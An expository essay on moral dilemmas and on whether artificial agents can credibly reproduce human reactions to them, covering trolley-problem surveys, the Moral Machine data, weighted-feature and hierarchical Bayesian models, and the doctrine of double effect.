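# Modelling human reactions to moral dilemmas in artificial agents, and whether they can be credible

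## What is a moral dilemma, and what is a credible reaction to one?

A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent has moral reason to do each of two things but cannot do both. Psychologists study people's reactions to dilemmas, and computer scientists try to reproduce those reactions in artificial agents, meaning programs that judge, choose or converse. Both groups rely heavily on two imagined accidents in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on a railway track. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a large man, and can save the five only by pushing him off so that his body stops the trolley. People respond differently to the two cases, although intervening in either one kills one person and saves five.

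Most people accept the sacrifice in the switch case, and many fewer accept it in the footbridge case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put both cases to 70,000 people in ten languages. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case, 51% in the footbridge case, and 72% in a variant where the bystander diverts the trolley onto a loop of track and one worker's body stops it. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country, but the percentages varied a good deal, and respondents in the United States were much more willing to endorse the sacrifice than respondents in China or Japan. The percentages are weaker evidence than the ranking because the participants were volunteers on a popular website, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. This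 may partly explain the rather high footbridge figure, though they also cite data in which acceptance of such sacrifices reaches 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. Psychologists disagree about why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, since pushing the man both makes his death the means of saving the five and requires force against him.

### Hard conflicts and genuine dilemmas

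In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone out of his mind. Repaying debts conflicts with protecting people from harm, but hardly anyone finds the case difficult, because protection from harm comes first and the owner can have his weapon back when he recovers. Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case. A student in occupied France, whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, wanted to join the Free French forces and believed he had a duty to fight. He also believed he had a duty to stay with his mother, who lived with him and whose only consolation he was.

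According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent in a dilemma is required to do each of two actions and can do each of them, but cannot do both. The entry counts a dilemma as *genuine* only if neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's case fails this condition. The student's case is open to dispute, because he may have been unsure of his duty only because he did not know how much difference he would make to the war. His conflict would then be epistemic, meaning that one requirement did take priority but he could not tell which. Everyone agrees that epistemic conflicts occur, but not on whether there are also conflicts that no further knowledge would settle.

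A fixed ranking of moral rules doesn't seem to resolve every moral dilemma. The philosopher W. D. Ross pointed out in 1930 that no such ranking looks right, because preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a small promise, but keeping an important promise can outweigh preventing a slight harm. A ranking also doesn't help when a single rule conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother that she must choose which of her two children will live, and that both will die if she refuses. Her duty to save her child applies equally to both children, and a rule can hardly override itself.

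Those who deny that genuine dilemmas exist answer that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, and that she fulfils it whichever she saves. This sounds natural enough when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning strangers, since few people would say that the rescuer does wrong, but it sounds less natural for Sophie. Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that morality forbids every option open to her, whereas the rescuer only has to leave one of two good acts undone.

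Experimenters use the word "dilemma" broadly, and it is doubtful how many of their cases are genuine dilemmas. For a respondent who thinks that five lives plainly outweigh one, the switch case is a conflict with an answer, like Plato's. The survey figures don't show how many respondents thought otherwise. Awad and colleagues showed two pictures, one for each option, and kept only the people who answered all three cases, so a participant who believed that both options were wrong had to pick one to be included.

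### The argument that genuine dilemmas are impossible

Many philosophers have assumed that a sound moral theory rules genuine dilemmas out. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, remarked that they had seldom argued for the assumption, and set out a proof that the existence of dilemmas clashes with two principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation. For any two actions A and B:

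1. The agent ought to do A.
2. The agent ought to do B.
3. The agent cannot do both A and B.
4. If the agent ought to do A and ought to do B, then the agent ought to do both. (This is the agglomeration principle: duties combine.)
5. If the agent ought to do both, then the agent can do both. (This applies the principle that "ought" implies "can".)
6. So the agent ought to do both. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
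7. So it is not the case that the agent ought to do both. (From 3 and 5.)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so we must reject at least one of the first five lines. Lines 1 to 3 only state that a dilemma exists. This matters to programmers as well as philosophers, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A program that accepted all five premises and reasoned classically could therefore derive any duty.

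Bernard Williams, whose 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency* did much to start the modern debate, rejected the agglomeration principle. His reason, quoted by Beirlaen (2011) in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, was that someone aware of the conflict thinks that he ought to do *each* of the things, but does not think that he ought to do *both*. Williams found the same pattern in "can", since the student can stay and can go, but cannot do both. He therefore kept "ought" implies "can", at least for this purpose, and did not reach line 6. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead treated dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought" implies "can".

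Beirlaen accepts Williams's picture of moral conflict but thinks that his solution, rejecting agglomeration (the rule that joins two duties into one), blocks inferences we should keep. Suppose that Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and that as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He clearly ought to perform the service, but standard deontic logic can derive this only by first joining the two duties. Beirlaen proposes to let duties combine only where the agent can fulfil both. Smith can serve without fighting, so his duties combine and the conclusion follows. The duties of Sartre's student do not combine, because he cannot both stay and go, so no contradiction arises. This looks like the right solution, though Beirlaen left the detailed axioms for later work.

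Another proof does not rely on agglomeration. Its first premise is that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. Its second is that obligations carry over, so that if A is obligatory and doing A makes B unavoidable, B is obligatory too. Suppose that the student ought to stay and ought to fight. If he fights, he does not stay. Since he ought to fight, he ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay, so staying is both obligatory and forbidden. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McConnell recommends this proof to opponents of dilemmas because he thinks its premises have the better claim to be conceptual truths. Defenders commonly deny that obligations carry over, and they have some independent reason to do so. One ought to help a man whom robbers have attacked, and helping him presupposes the attack, but nobody concludes that the attack ought to have happened.

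In 1980 the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus defended the existence of moral dilemmas by rejecting the assumption that a moral code which produces them must be inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Greenspan (1983) illustrates this view with a doctor who ought to save each of two patients equally in need but can save only one. The doctor could save both in a possible world where they fell ill on different days, so the rule that generates the conflict is consistent. Marcus's definition does not by itself show which line of McConnell's proof is false, and anyone who agrees with her that dilemmas are real still has to give up one of the principles. The definition is also little help to a person facing a dilemma. A defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and be candid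 with the court still has to choose between these duties when her client commits perjury, even if she could fulfil both in another possible world.

McConnell keeps both principles and denies that lines 1 to 3 can all be true. Wanting to avoid a contradiction is not enough to justify this, so he also appeals to how people behave. People in an apparent dilemma ask for advice beforehand and wonder afterwards whether they did the right thing. Both responses seem reasonable, and both make sense if there is one thing the agent ought to do but the agent doesn't know which. In a genuine dilemma, an adviser could only say that the agent ought to do each of the two things, which the agent already knew.

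Defenders of genuine dilemmas can answer that nobody can be sure of being in one, so it is prudent to ask for advice. McConnell replies that if they treat every case as possibly resolvable, they have no grounds for calling any particular case genuine. This reply has some force for Sartre's student, who might have learned something about the war or his mother that settled the matter. It has less force for Sophie, because it is hard to see what fact an adviser could give her that would tell her which child to save.

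### Moral residue

Defenders of genuine dilemmas draw their main evidence from what people feel afterwards. Moral residue is the regret, guilt or duty to make amends that remains after a justified choice in a dilemma. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, summarises the argument. Guilt is appropriate only if the agent ought to have acted otherwise. In some difficult choices, guilt is appropriate whatever the agent does. In those cases, the agent ought to have acted otherwise whatever he did, which is what it means to face a genuine dilemma. Sophie will feel enormous guilt whichever child she saves, and if she felt none, we would think something was wrong with her.

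Williams supported the argument by comparing conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire, a comparison Johnson discusses in a McMaster University thesis on the debate. When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false, and discovering the conflict weakens both until we find out which. But someone who wants two things and cannot have both may go on wanting the one he gave up. Williams held that moral claims resemble desires in this respect, so a duty one did not act on can still apply and be a proper object of regret. A program that settles a conflict by deleting the losing obligation treats it like a false belief, and afterwards has nothing from which to compute regret.

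McConnell replies by distinguishing regret from remorse. Remorse, like guilt, includes the belief that one has done wrong, whereas regret requires only the thought that something bad has happened or something good has been lost. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain she inflicts, but she will not think that she acted wrongly. So it is true that Sartre's student should feel regret whatever he does, but this proves nothing about dilemmas. To claim that he should feel remorse is to assume that he did wrong, which was the point at issue.

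Even a duty to make amends does not prove that someone acted wrongly. Ross observed that a person who breaks a minor promise to help someone in need should make it up to the promisee, although breaking the promise was right. Guilt can also be understandable when a person was not at fault and made no choice. The Stanford entry describes Bill, who is driving carefully and has the right of way when a boy on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill is not legally or morally to blame, but most people would find it hard to understand him if he calmly said that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology.

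This seems to succeed as a reply to the inference from residue to genuine dilemmas, but it does not deny the residue itself. Both sides accept that some painful feeling is fitting after such a choice, so on either view an artificial agent that chose and then carried on as if nothing had been lost would be missing part of the human reaction. The two sides would disagree about whether its designers should aim for guilt, which requires the agent to represent its own act as wrong, or regret, which requires it only to represent a loss.

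### The parts of a reaction

The student had to notice that two duties applied to him and clashed, judge what was right or permissible, and choose. Had he left for the Free French, he would have felt the loss and had to justify himself to his mother, and he might have tried to make amends by writing or sending money. Noticing, judging, choosing, feeling, justifying and making amends can together be called a reaction to a dilemma.

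The parts of a reaction can conflict, and they do not always occur in the same order. A judgment is about what is permissible or right, whereas a choice is what the agent does or says it would do, so a man may judge that he ought to push but find that he cannot bring himself to. Anticipated guilt can influence a choice before the agent acts, and McConnell notes that some agents recognise the conflict only afterwards. Many judgments are moral intuitions, which come to mind without conscious reasoning, and in those cases the justification comes after the judgment.

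Most experiments measure only a judgment or a hypothetical choice. Awad and colleagues asked participants "What should the man in blue do?", which calls for a judgment about somebody else, although they describe the responses as moral decisions. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of whether an act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. In one of their stories, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. Each story has eight versions, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to intervene. One hundred participants judged sixteen items each.

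The design suits its purpose because it changes one fact at a time. Participants found an act less permissible when the harm was a means to the good outcome and when the harm was avoidable. Avoidability had more than twice the effect. Whether the agent acted or stood by made no clear difference. But the stories begin by saying that the character "faces a moral dilemma", so participants didn't have to notice the dilemma themselves. Fränken and colleagues also used only mild harms, since severe harm can mask the other effects. The study collected only ratings, and did not measure what participants felt, how they would defend their answers, or what they thought the architect owed to the residents. Programmers who fit a model to such ratings have tested it on one or at most two parts of the reaction, and success there is not evidence about the others.

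### Four standards of credibility

People who call an artificial agent's reaction credible may mean any of four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

They may mean predictive fit, which requires the model's responses to match people's, including how they vary. A program that endorsed the sacrifice at random, 81% of the time in the switch case and 51% of the time in the footbridge case, would over many runs reproduce the averages that Awad and colleagues found. But if the switch case were changed so that the trolley's brakes worked and it would stop well short of the five, the program would still send it into the lone worker about four times out of five. The program has a kind of predictive fit but no sensitivity to reasons, which requires a reaction to change when morally relevant facts change and stay the same when irrelevant ones do.

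An agent can also be sensitive to reasons yet fit the human data badly, because people's answers do not depend on reasons alone. In the 42-country survey, endorsement of the sacrifice rose with relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society form new relationships. The correlation across countries was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid holding or voicing opinions that would make them look untrustworthy. This may well explain the answers, but it is no reason for or against pushing a man off a bridge. An agent that responded only to the morally relevant facts would not reproduce this influence, so it could not fit the data perfectly across countries.

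A reaction is believable if observers accept it as one that the particular agent or character would have. The Moral Turing Test, in which judges compare a machine's moral answers with a person's, applies a version of this standard. A fanatic in a novel who would push anyone off any bridge can be thoroughly believable, even though few real people would answer as he does. A reaction can also be believable when the character has no thoughts or feelings. When a video game character lowers its eyes after a killing and says that it will never forgive itself, the player is moved, although a writer supplied the line and an animator the gesture.

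That character lacks sincerity. A reaction is sincere if the agent has the attitude or feeling it expresses. Sincerity does not guarantee believability either. In a slightly changed version of Bill's accident, he might be sick with guilt but tell the police so in such a level voice that everyone present thinks he felt nothing.

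## Can weighing features predict what people choose?

The simplest way to predict people's answers from the facts of a dilemma is to score the two outcomes and compare the scores. A modeller lists each outcome's features, such as how many people survive, how old they are, whether they were breaking the law, and whether the agent had to intervene. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if it draws people towards an outcome and negative if it puts them off. The modeller multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the outcome's utility, which here means only a score, not anyone's happiness.

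Suppose that the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. If the car stays on course, it will kill three pedestrians, two adults and a child, who are crossing against the light. If it swerves into a barrier, it will kill its only passenger, an adult. Take some invented weights: 0.6 for each person spared, another 0.5 if that person is a child, −0.2 if the person was crossing illegally, and −0.3 for swerving. Swerving spares the three pedestrians and scores 1.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.4. Staying on course spares the passenger and scores 0.6. The difference, U, is 0.8, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

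P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

For U = 0.8 this comes to about 0.69, so the model predicts that roughly 69 people in 100 would tell the car to swerve. If the two utilities were equal, the probability would be 0.5. If the pedestrians had a green light, U would rise to 1.4 and the probability to 0.80. Unlike a program that answers at random, the weighted sum responds to facts, but only to those on its list, so the prediction would still be 0.69 if the passenger had sabotaged the brakes himself.

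### The Moral Machine experiment

To estimate real weights, a modeller needs answers to many dilemmas in which the features vary independently. Otherwise a preference for the young may look just like a preference for people who obey traffic lights. The best-known source is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reports 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

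Visitors to the site see a self-driving car with failed brakes, a picture of each possible outcome, and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" They answer by clicking on one picture. Each outcome spares one group of one to five characters and kills another. The twenty kinds of character include doctors, criminals, pregnant women, dogs and cats. A session consists of two dilemmas each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number, plus a thirteenth that is completely random. The site also randomises which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

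For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely people were to spare characters with it than characters with its opposite, averaging over everything else. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, or about three times in four when choosing between the two. They only weakly preferred to keep the car on course, although reluctance to intervene is central to most discussions of trolley cases. Nearly half a million people also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these changed any preference by more than 10 percentage points, and none reversed one.

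Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia and Pakistan. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. People in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and the physically fit. The preference for sparing people who cross legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, though across individual countries it rose with national income and the rule of law.

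The project's public website rescales the country scores so that the weakest preference among 117 countries is 0 and the strongest is 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores as a benchmark for robots run by language models. For sparing the many, it gives 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's zero means that no other country on the list had a weaker preference, not that Japanese respondents were indifferent to numbers. The contrast between the United States and both China and Japan agrees with the 42-country trolley survey.

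Visitors to the site chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. But they offer some evidence that the differences between countries are real. The further a country was from the United States on the World Values Survey, a long-running study of cultural attitudes, the further its Moral Machine preferences tended to be from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. The dilemmas are also much simpler than real accidents, since visitors know for certain who will die and who is a doctor, and none of the characters is a visitor's own child.

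### How much the features predict

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) tested several models on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It fitted each model to 80% of the decisions and counted how often the model predicted the person's choice in the remaining 20%.

| Model | What it uses | Correct answers |
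|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Penalties for swerving and for sparing people who cross illegally | 63.0% |
| Characters only | A value for each of the twenty kinds of character | 71.9% |
| Characters and rules | All 22 weights together | 75.6% |
| Neural network | The same facts, combined in any way that helps | 76.8% |
| Upper limit | The majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The 22 weights did almost as well as a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable parameters. This is strong evidence that people's answers to these dilemmas are approximately a weighted sum. The upper limit on accuracy looks low only because people disagree. If 70% of respondents want the car to swerve in a dilemma, a model with no information about the individual respondent cannot be right more than 70% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the limit from the same answers they then used to test it,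 so the true limit is probably a little lower.

A model that predicts well on average can still make systematic mistakes. When the car could either hit a person crossing illegally or swerve into an animal crossing legally, most respondents saved the person. The 22-weight model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for law-breaking and swerving together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In the worst case, it predicted that 70% would sacrifice the person, but only 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a rule that humans come before animals. The revised model then mispredicted choices about criminals, so they had to exempt criminals from the rule. In a follow-up experiment, people saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28% less often than they saved other people over dogs.

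If people simply summed the values, adding the same woman to both groups would also change nothing, since her value cancels out. Usually it changed little. But when children were crossing illegally, respondents were more forgiving if the children were alone than if an adult was with them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who do not know they are doing wrong, and think that an adult should have known better. The explanation is sensible, and a second experiment largely confirmed the pattern. When the researchers added the exceptions as extra features, the model reached 76.8%, the same as the neural network. But they had to find each exception by looking through the model's errors, and come up with the explanations themselves.

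Agrawal and colleagues also found that in one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% sacrificed the humans. They treat the result as noise, but chance alone could hardly shift 649 independent answers that far, so there was probably some fault in how the site collected them.

### Learning one person's weights from a few answers

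A model can beat the upper limit in the table only if it uses information about the person answering. But one session yields thirteen answers, too few to estimate each person's weights separately. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* by assuming that people in a group resemble each other.

The model describes an outcome with 24 entries, which count the characters of each kind and record facts such as who is crossing on a red light. To reduce the number of weights, it uses a table of ones and zeros to convert these entries into 18 more abstract dimensions. An old man, for example, counts as both male and old, and an old woman as female and old, so what the model learns about old men helps it predict answers about old women. It then applies the weighted sum and logistic function described above, with a separate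 set of weights for each respondent.

They then tied the respondents together. The model treats person *i*'s weights, *w*ᵢ, as a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, here extended to 18 dimensions:

*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

The centre, *w*ᵍ, is the group norm, or the typical weights in the group. Σᵍ describes how widely members differ on each dimension and which weights tend to go together. Both have prior distributions, which express what the modeller assumes before seeing any answers. Statisticians call the model hierarchical because it has distributions at two levels, one for individuals and one for the group. Bayesian inference uses the answers to estimate the weights that probably produced them.

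The model starts by giving a new respondent the group's typical weights, then adjusts them as she answers. If she protects infants more than most people do, her weight for infants goes up. Her weight for pregnant women also goes up if the two weights are positively correlated in the group, even if she has not yet seen a pregnant character.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of between 4 and 128 people, drawn from 10,000 respondents. They fitted it to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two gave everybody the same weights, one for the characters and the other for the abstract dimensions. The third fitted each person's weights separately, without using other people's answers. The full model improved steadily as the sample grew, but the third did not improve at all. Kim and colleagues credit the gains to the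 abstract dimensions, the individual weights and the shared norm. They published the accuracy rates only as a graph.

The test supports the general idea of learning about one person from others. It is weaker evidence that the model captures the norms of a particular culture, because Kim and colleagues treated each sample of site users as a single group in the test. They fit the model separately to 99 people from Denmark, but only to illustrate the inferred norm and individual weights.

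More recent work still uses weights of this kind, often to stand in for voters. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already used the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine users to build a system that votes on new dilemmas. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives each of 137 countries a set of 24 weights and treats each country as a voter. It leaves out countries whose weights predict fewer than half of the same answers used to estimate them, a low bar because random guessing would do as well. Neither study settles whether machines should follow such votes.

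### What the bell curve assumes

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, objected that using a normal distribution for moral weights is itself a claim about morality. Values far from the centre of a normal distribution are very rare, so this assumes that most people stay close to their group's norm and hardly anyone holds extreme views. A respondent who would sacrifice almost any number of adults to save a child is then so improbable that, with only eight answers from her, the model will estimate her views as more moderate than they are. Sivill suspected that Kim and colleagues had chosen the distribution mainly for convenience.

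She rebuilt the model with data from a German virtual-reality study, in which 201 people completed a series of drives and had to steer into one of two lanes, each with something or someone in the way. She preferred these data partly because she doubted that visitors to a game-like website take its questions seriously. Her version of the original model predicted 82% of the choices. This figure is not directly comparable with those for the Moral Machine, because the German study used only a few characters, all male.

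Sivill tried two less restrictive assumptions. In one, she replaced the narrow normal prior for how much weights vary between people with a half-Cauchy prior, which allows very large differences. In the other, she drew the weights from a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more common. The half-Cauchy prior improved accuracy by a statistically significant margin and gave the most consistent results. Both changes together produced the best single result but were less stable. Her objection seems to be right, at least for these data. It matters most when there are few answers per person, which is the situation Kim and colleagues designed their model for.

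Her other proposal used people's stated principles. After driving, participants had rated general statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others." Sivill moved the centre of each person's distribution halfway from the group norm towards these ratings, and accuracy rose to 85.5%, her highest figure. She took this as support for the view that people combine rules with a concern for outcomes. The improvement may show only that a model predicts someone better when it has more information about them. The result also varied a good deal with the part of the data she used for testing.

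Sivill also argued that adding up weighted features amounts to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. This goes too far, because a model can put a weight on swerving or law-breaking, neither of which is a consequence for anybody's welfare. But she has a point about absolute rules. If swerving had a weight of −5 in the car example, the car would usually stay on course, but sparing nine more people would add 5.4 and make it swerve. Someone who believes that one must never intervene to kill would not swerve for any number of people, so no finite weight can represent that belief exactly.

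### Choosing the features

The Moral Machine's designers decided in advance which features would vary, so anyone modelling the answers already knows most of what to include. Other dilemmas come with no such list, so when Sivill applied the method to twenty dilemmas, on subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, she had to invent the features herself. Accuracy rose as she added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven, the calculation did not converge.

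In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model propose the features. The model wrote reasons for choosing each of two actions in everyday dilemmas, then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and respect for tradition. The researchers asked 450 people to make twenty choices each and fitted ten weights to each person's choices, one for each dimension. For choices not used in the fitting, predictions from these weights were 8.1 percentage points better than predictions from ten arbitrary dimensions.

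Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared their named dimensions with a stronger alternative than arbitrary ones, ten dimensions chosen by a standard statistical method to capture as much of the variation between the actions as possible. The named dimensions did somewhat better on moral dilemmas, which suggests that a modeller can use weights people understand without losing accuracy. Some participants could also correct the model's guesses about their values, which raised accuracy on moral dilemmas by another 2.3 or 4.5 points, depending on how they made the corrections. In a parallel study of films, however, people preferred the description of their tastes that included their corrections even where the corrections had not improved the predictions. So the fact that a person recognises herself in a list of weights does not show that the list is accurate.

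### What a weighted sum leaves out

People tend to think they decide by weighing features. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants who had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney rated five descriptions of how they decided. Most gave the highest scores to if-then rules and to weighing features, and many picked weighing as the best match. But when interviewers asked about the weights, participants could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

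Someone may also reach the same answers as a weighted sum by a different method. One of the simulated decision-makers in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) counts how many features favour each patient and picks the patient with more. A weighted sum could match most of those choices without following the same steps. The fit would then be poor evidence of how the decision-maker chooses, even though it would be good evidence of what the decision-maker will choose next.

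A weighted sum also cannot distinguish a person who is torn from one who doesn't care. Kim and colleagues found that Moral Machine users in the United States took longer over dilemmas for which the model gave probabilities close to 0.5. They concluded that the model is a good representation of how people resolve dilemmas, and attributed the delay to indifference between the options. But people can also hesitate because both options matter a great deal to them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) contrasts a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers with a choice between a plastic bag and an old sandwich. If a model gives both choices a probability of 0.5, its output doesn't show that only the first is a dilemma.

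Flanigan and Si keep the considerations for each option in separate totals. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, and if both are large and close together, the person is in conflict. In the car example, the number of lives and the presence of a child count 1.7 in favour of swerving, while law-breaking and the swerve itself count 0.9 against. In another case, considerations worth 0.8 might favour swerving, with nothing against it. The difference is 0.8 in both cases, so the ordinary model predicts the same 0.69 probability of swerving, although only the first case involves any conflict. Flanigan and Si prove that models based on a difference between two scores are the special case of their model in which neither conflict nor indifference can occur. Data from the Moral Machine could not have corrected this, because participants had no button for "I can't decide".

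They also point out that some people care about the pattern of decisions as well as each decision. Suppose someone wants two people to get one gift each. If she is asked only about the first gift, she has equal reason to name either person, because her preference depends on who gets the second. Her answers would look like indifference, and no number of similar questions would reveal that she cares about equality. Answers to the Moral Machine would likewise fail to show that someone wants a self-driving car not to sacrifice the same kind of person every time.

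Finally, a weight does not explain why a feature matters. A model that includes only the number of people, their ages, law-breaking and intervention must give the switch and footbridge cases the same probability, although people accept the sacrifice much more often in the switch case. Adding a feature called "pushes a man off a bridge", with a weight of about −1.4, would reproduce both averages in the 42-country survey. But that weight is calculated from the difference between the cases, so it cannot explain the difference. It would be the same whether people objected to the physical force or to using the man's body to stop the trolley, and it would not help predict what they would say if a trapdoor dropped him onto the track instead.

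## Can rules about intention and cause reproduce human verdicts?

A model can distinguish the switch and footbridge cases without a special weight for pushing if it represents how the outcomes come about as well as what they are. In the footbridge case, the trolley stops because it hits the man. In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the trolley leaves their track, and hitting the lone worker does not help save them. Several models use this difference, and most draw on a principle from Catholic moral theology.

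### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect sets conditions under which someone may do a thing that has both a good and a bad effect. Thomas Aquinas may have had it in mind in the thirteenth century, when he argued that a person may kill an attacker to save his own life. According to the encyclopedia article *Double Effect, Principle of*, theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries worked out the details. Versions differ in wording and number of clauses, but RRM Academy's *The Principle of Double Effect in Ethics* gives a typical list:

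1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect does not cause the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.
5. There is no less troubling way to achieve the good effect.

The ban on using the bad effect to cause the good one is the easiest to turn into a program, because it concerns only causes. One can draw the causes in each case as arrows:

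- Switch: the trolley turns → the five live. Also, the trolley turns → it hits the worker → he dies.
- Footbridge: the trolley hits the man → it stops → the five live. Also, the trolley hits the man → he dies.

In the switch case, the rescue and the death are separate results of one event, a pattern that Fränken and colleagues call a common cause. In the footbridge case, the harm is a step in the causal chain that leads to the rescue. To tell the patterns apart, we can ask whether the same plan would still save the five if the one man were absent and everything else stayed the same. It would in the switch case, because the trolley could still be turned onto the side track, but not in the footbridge case, because there would be nobody to push off the bridge to stop the trolley.

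The clauses about importance and alternatives don't distinguish the two cases, since both acts save five people and kill one, and both stories rule out any other way to save the five. The clause about the act itself might, because turning a trolley seems neutral and shoving someone off a bridge doesn't. But simply labelling pushing as bad in itself explains no more than the weight of −1.4 did.

The verdict also depends on what counts as the bad effect. In the footbridge case, whoever pushes the man needs his body to stop the trolley, but does not need or want him to die. If the modeller removes only his death from the diagram, the five still live. A program that applies the rule literally could therefore classify his death as a side effect here too, and permit the push. To get the expected verdict, the modeller has to treat the collision itself as a harm.

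The doctrine is also very strict in its traditional form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that in Catholic applications the ban on killing an innocent person for a good end is absolute, so it would hold even if the trolley threatened five thousand people. Even Aquinas's example of self-defence is a problem for the doctrine, because the defender seems to survive as a result of killing the attacker. Some theologians concluded that God gives the defender special permission to kill directly.

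### The loop case

In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track, so a diverted trolley would reach the five from the other direction if it did not hit a heavy man on the loop and stop. The bystander pulls a lever, as in the switch case, but hitting the man is a causal step in saving the five, as in the footbridge case. The plan would fail without him, so the doctrine forbids it.

Most people in the 42-country survey nevertheless allowed it. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) compared it with a variant. About 5,000 visitors to a website judged whether various acts were permissible. In one story a heavy man on the loop stops the train, while in the other a heavy object stops it and a man happens to be standing in front. Both stories have a switch, a loop and one probable death, but only in the first does the rescue depend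 on hitting the man.

| Case | Does the plan work without the man? | Permissible (Hauser and colleagues) | Endorsed (Awad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes | 89% | 81% |
| Loop, with a heavy object behind the man | Yes | 72% | Not included |
| Loop, where the man's body stops the trolley | No | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge | No | 11% | 51% |

The 16-point difference between the two loop cases is good evidence that people care whether a harm is a means or a side effect, but it is much smaller than the 78-point difference between the switch and footbridge cases. Hauser and colleagues point out that the footbridge case also differs in other ways, since the agent touches the victim and creates a new threat to him instead of redirecting an existing one. Joshua Greene and colleagues tested the effect of force directly in *Pushing moral buttons* (2009). About twice as many people accepted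 the sacrifice when a switch dropped the man through a trapdoor as when someone pushed him. People apparently object both to using the man as a means and to using physical force on him.

The two surveys' results for the footbridge case differ considerably. One possible reason is that Hauser and colleagues used only each visitor's answer to the first dilemma they saw, whereas Awad and colleagues used answers from people who had completed all three cases and may have tried to be consistent. But the ranking of the cases is the same in both surveys, and Awad and colleagues take its consistency across countries as a sign that it reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. So the doctrine reproduces human verdicts well as one consideration among several, but badly as an absolute prohibition.

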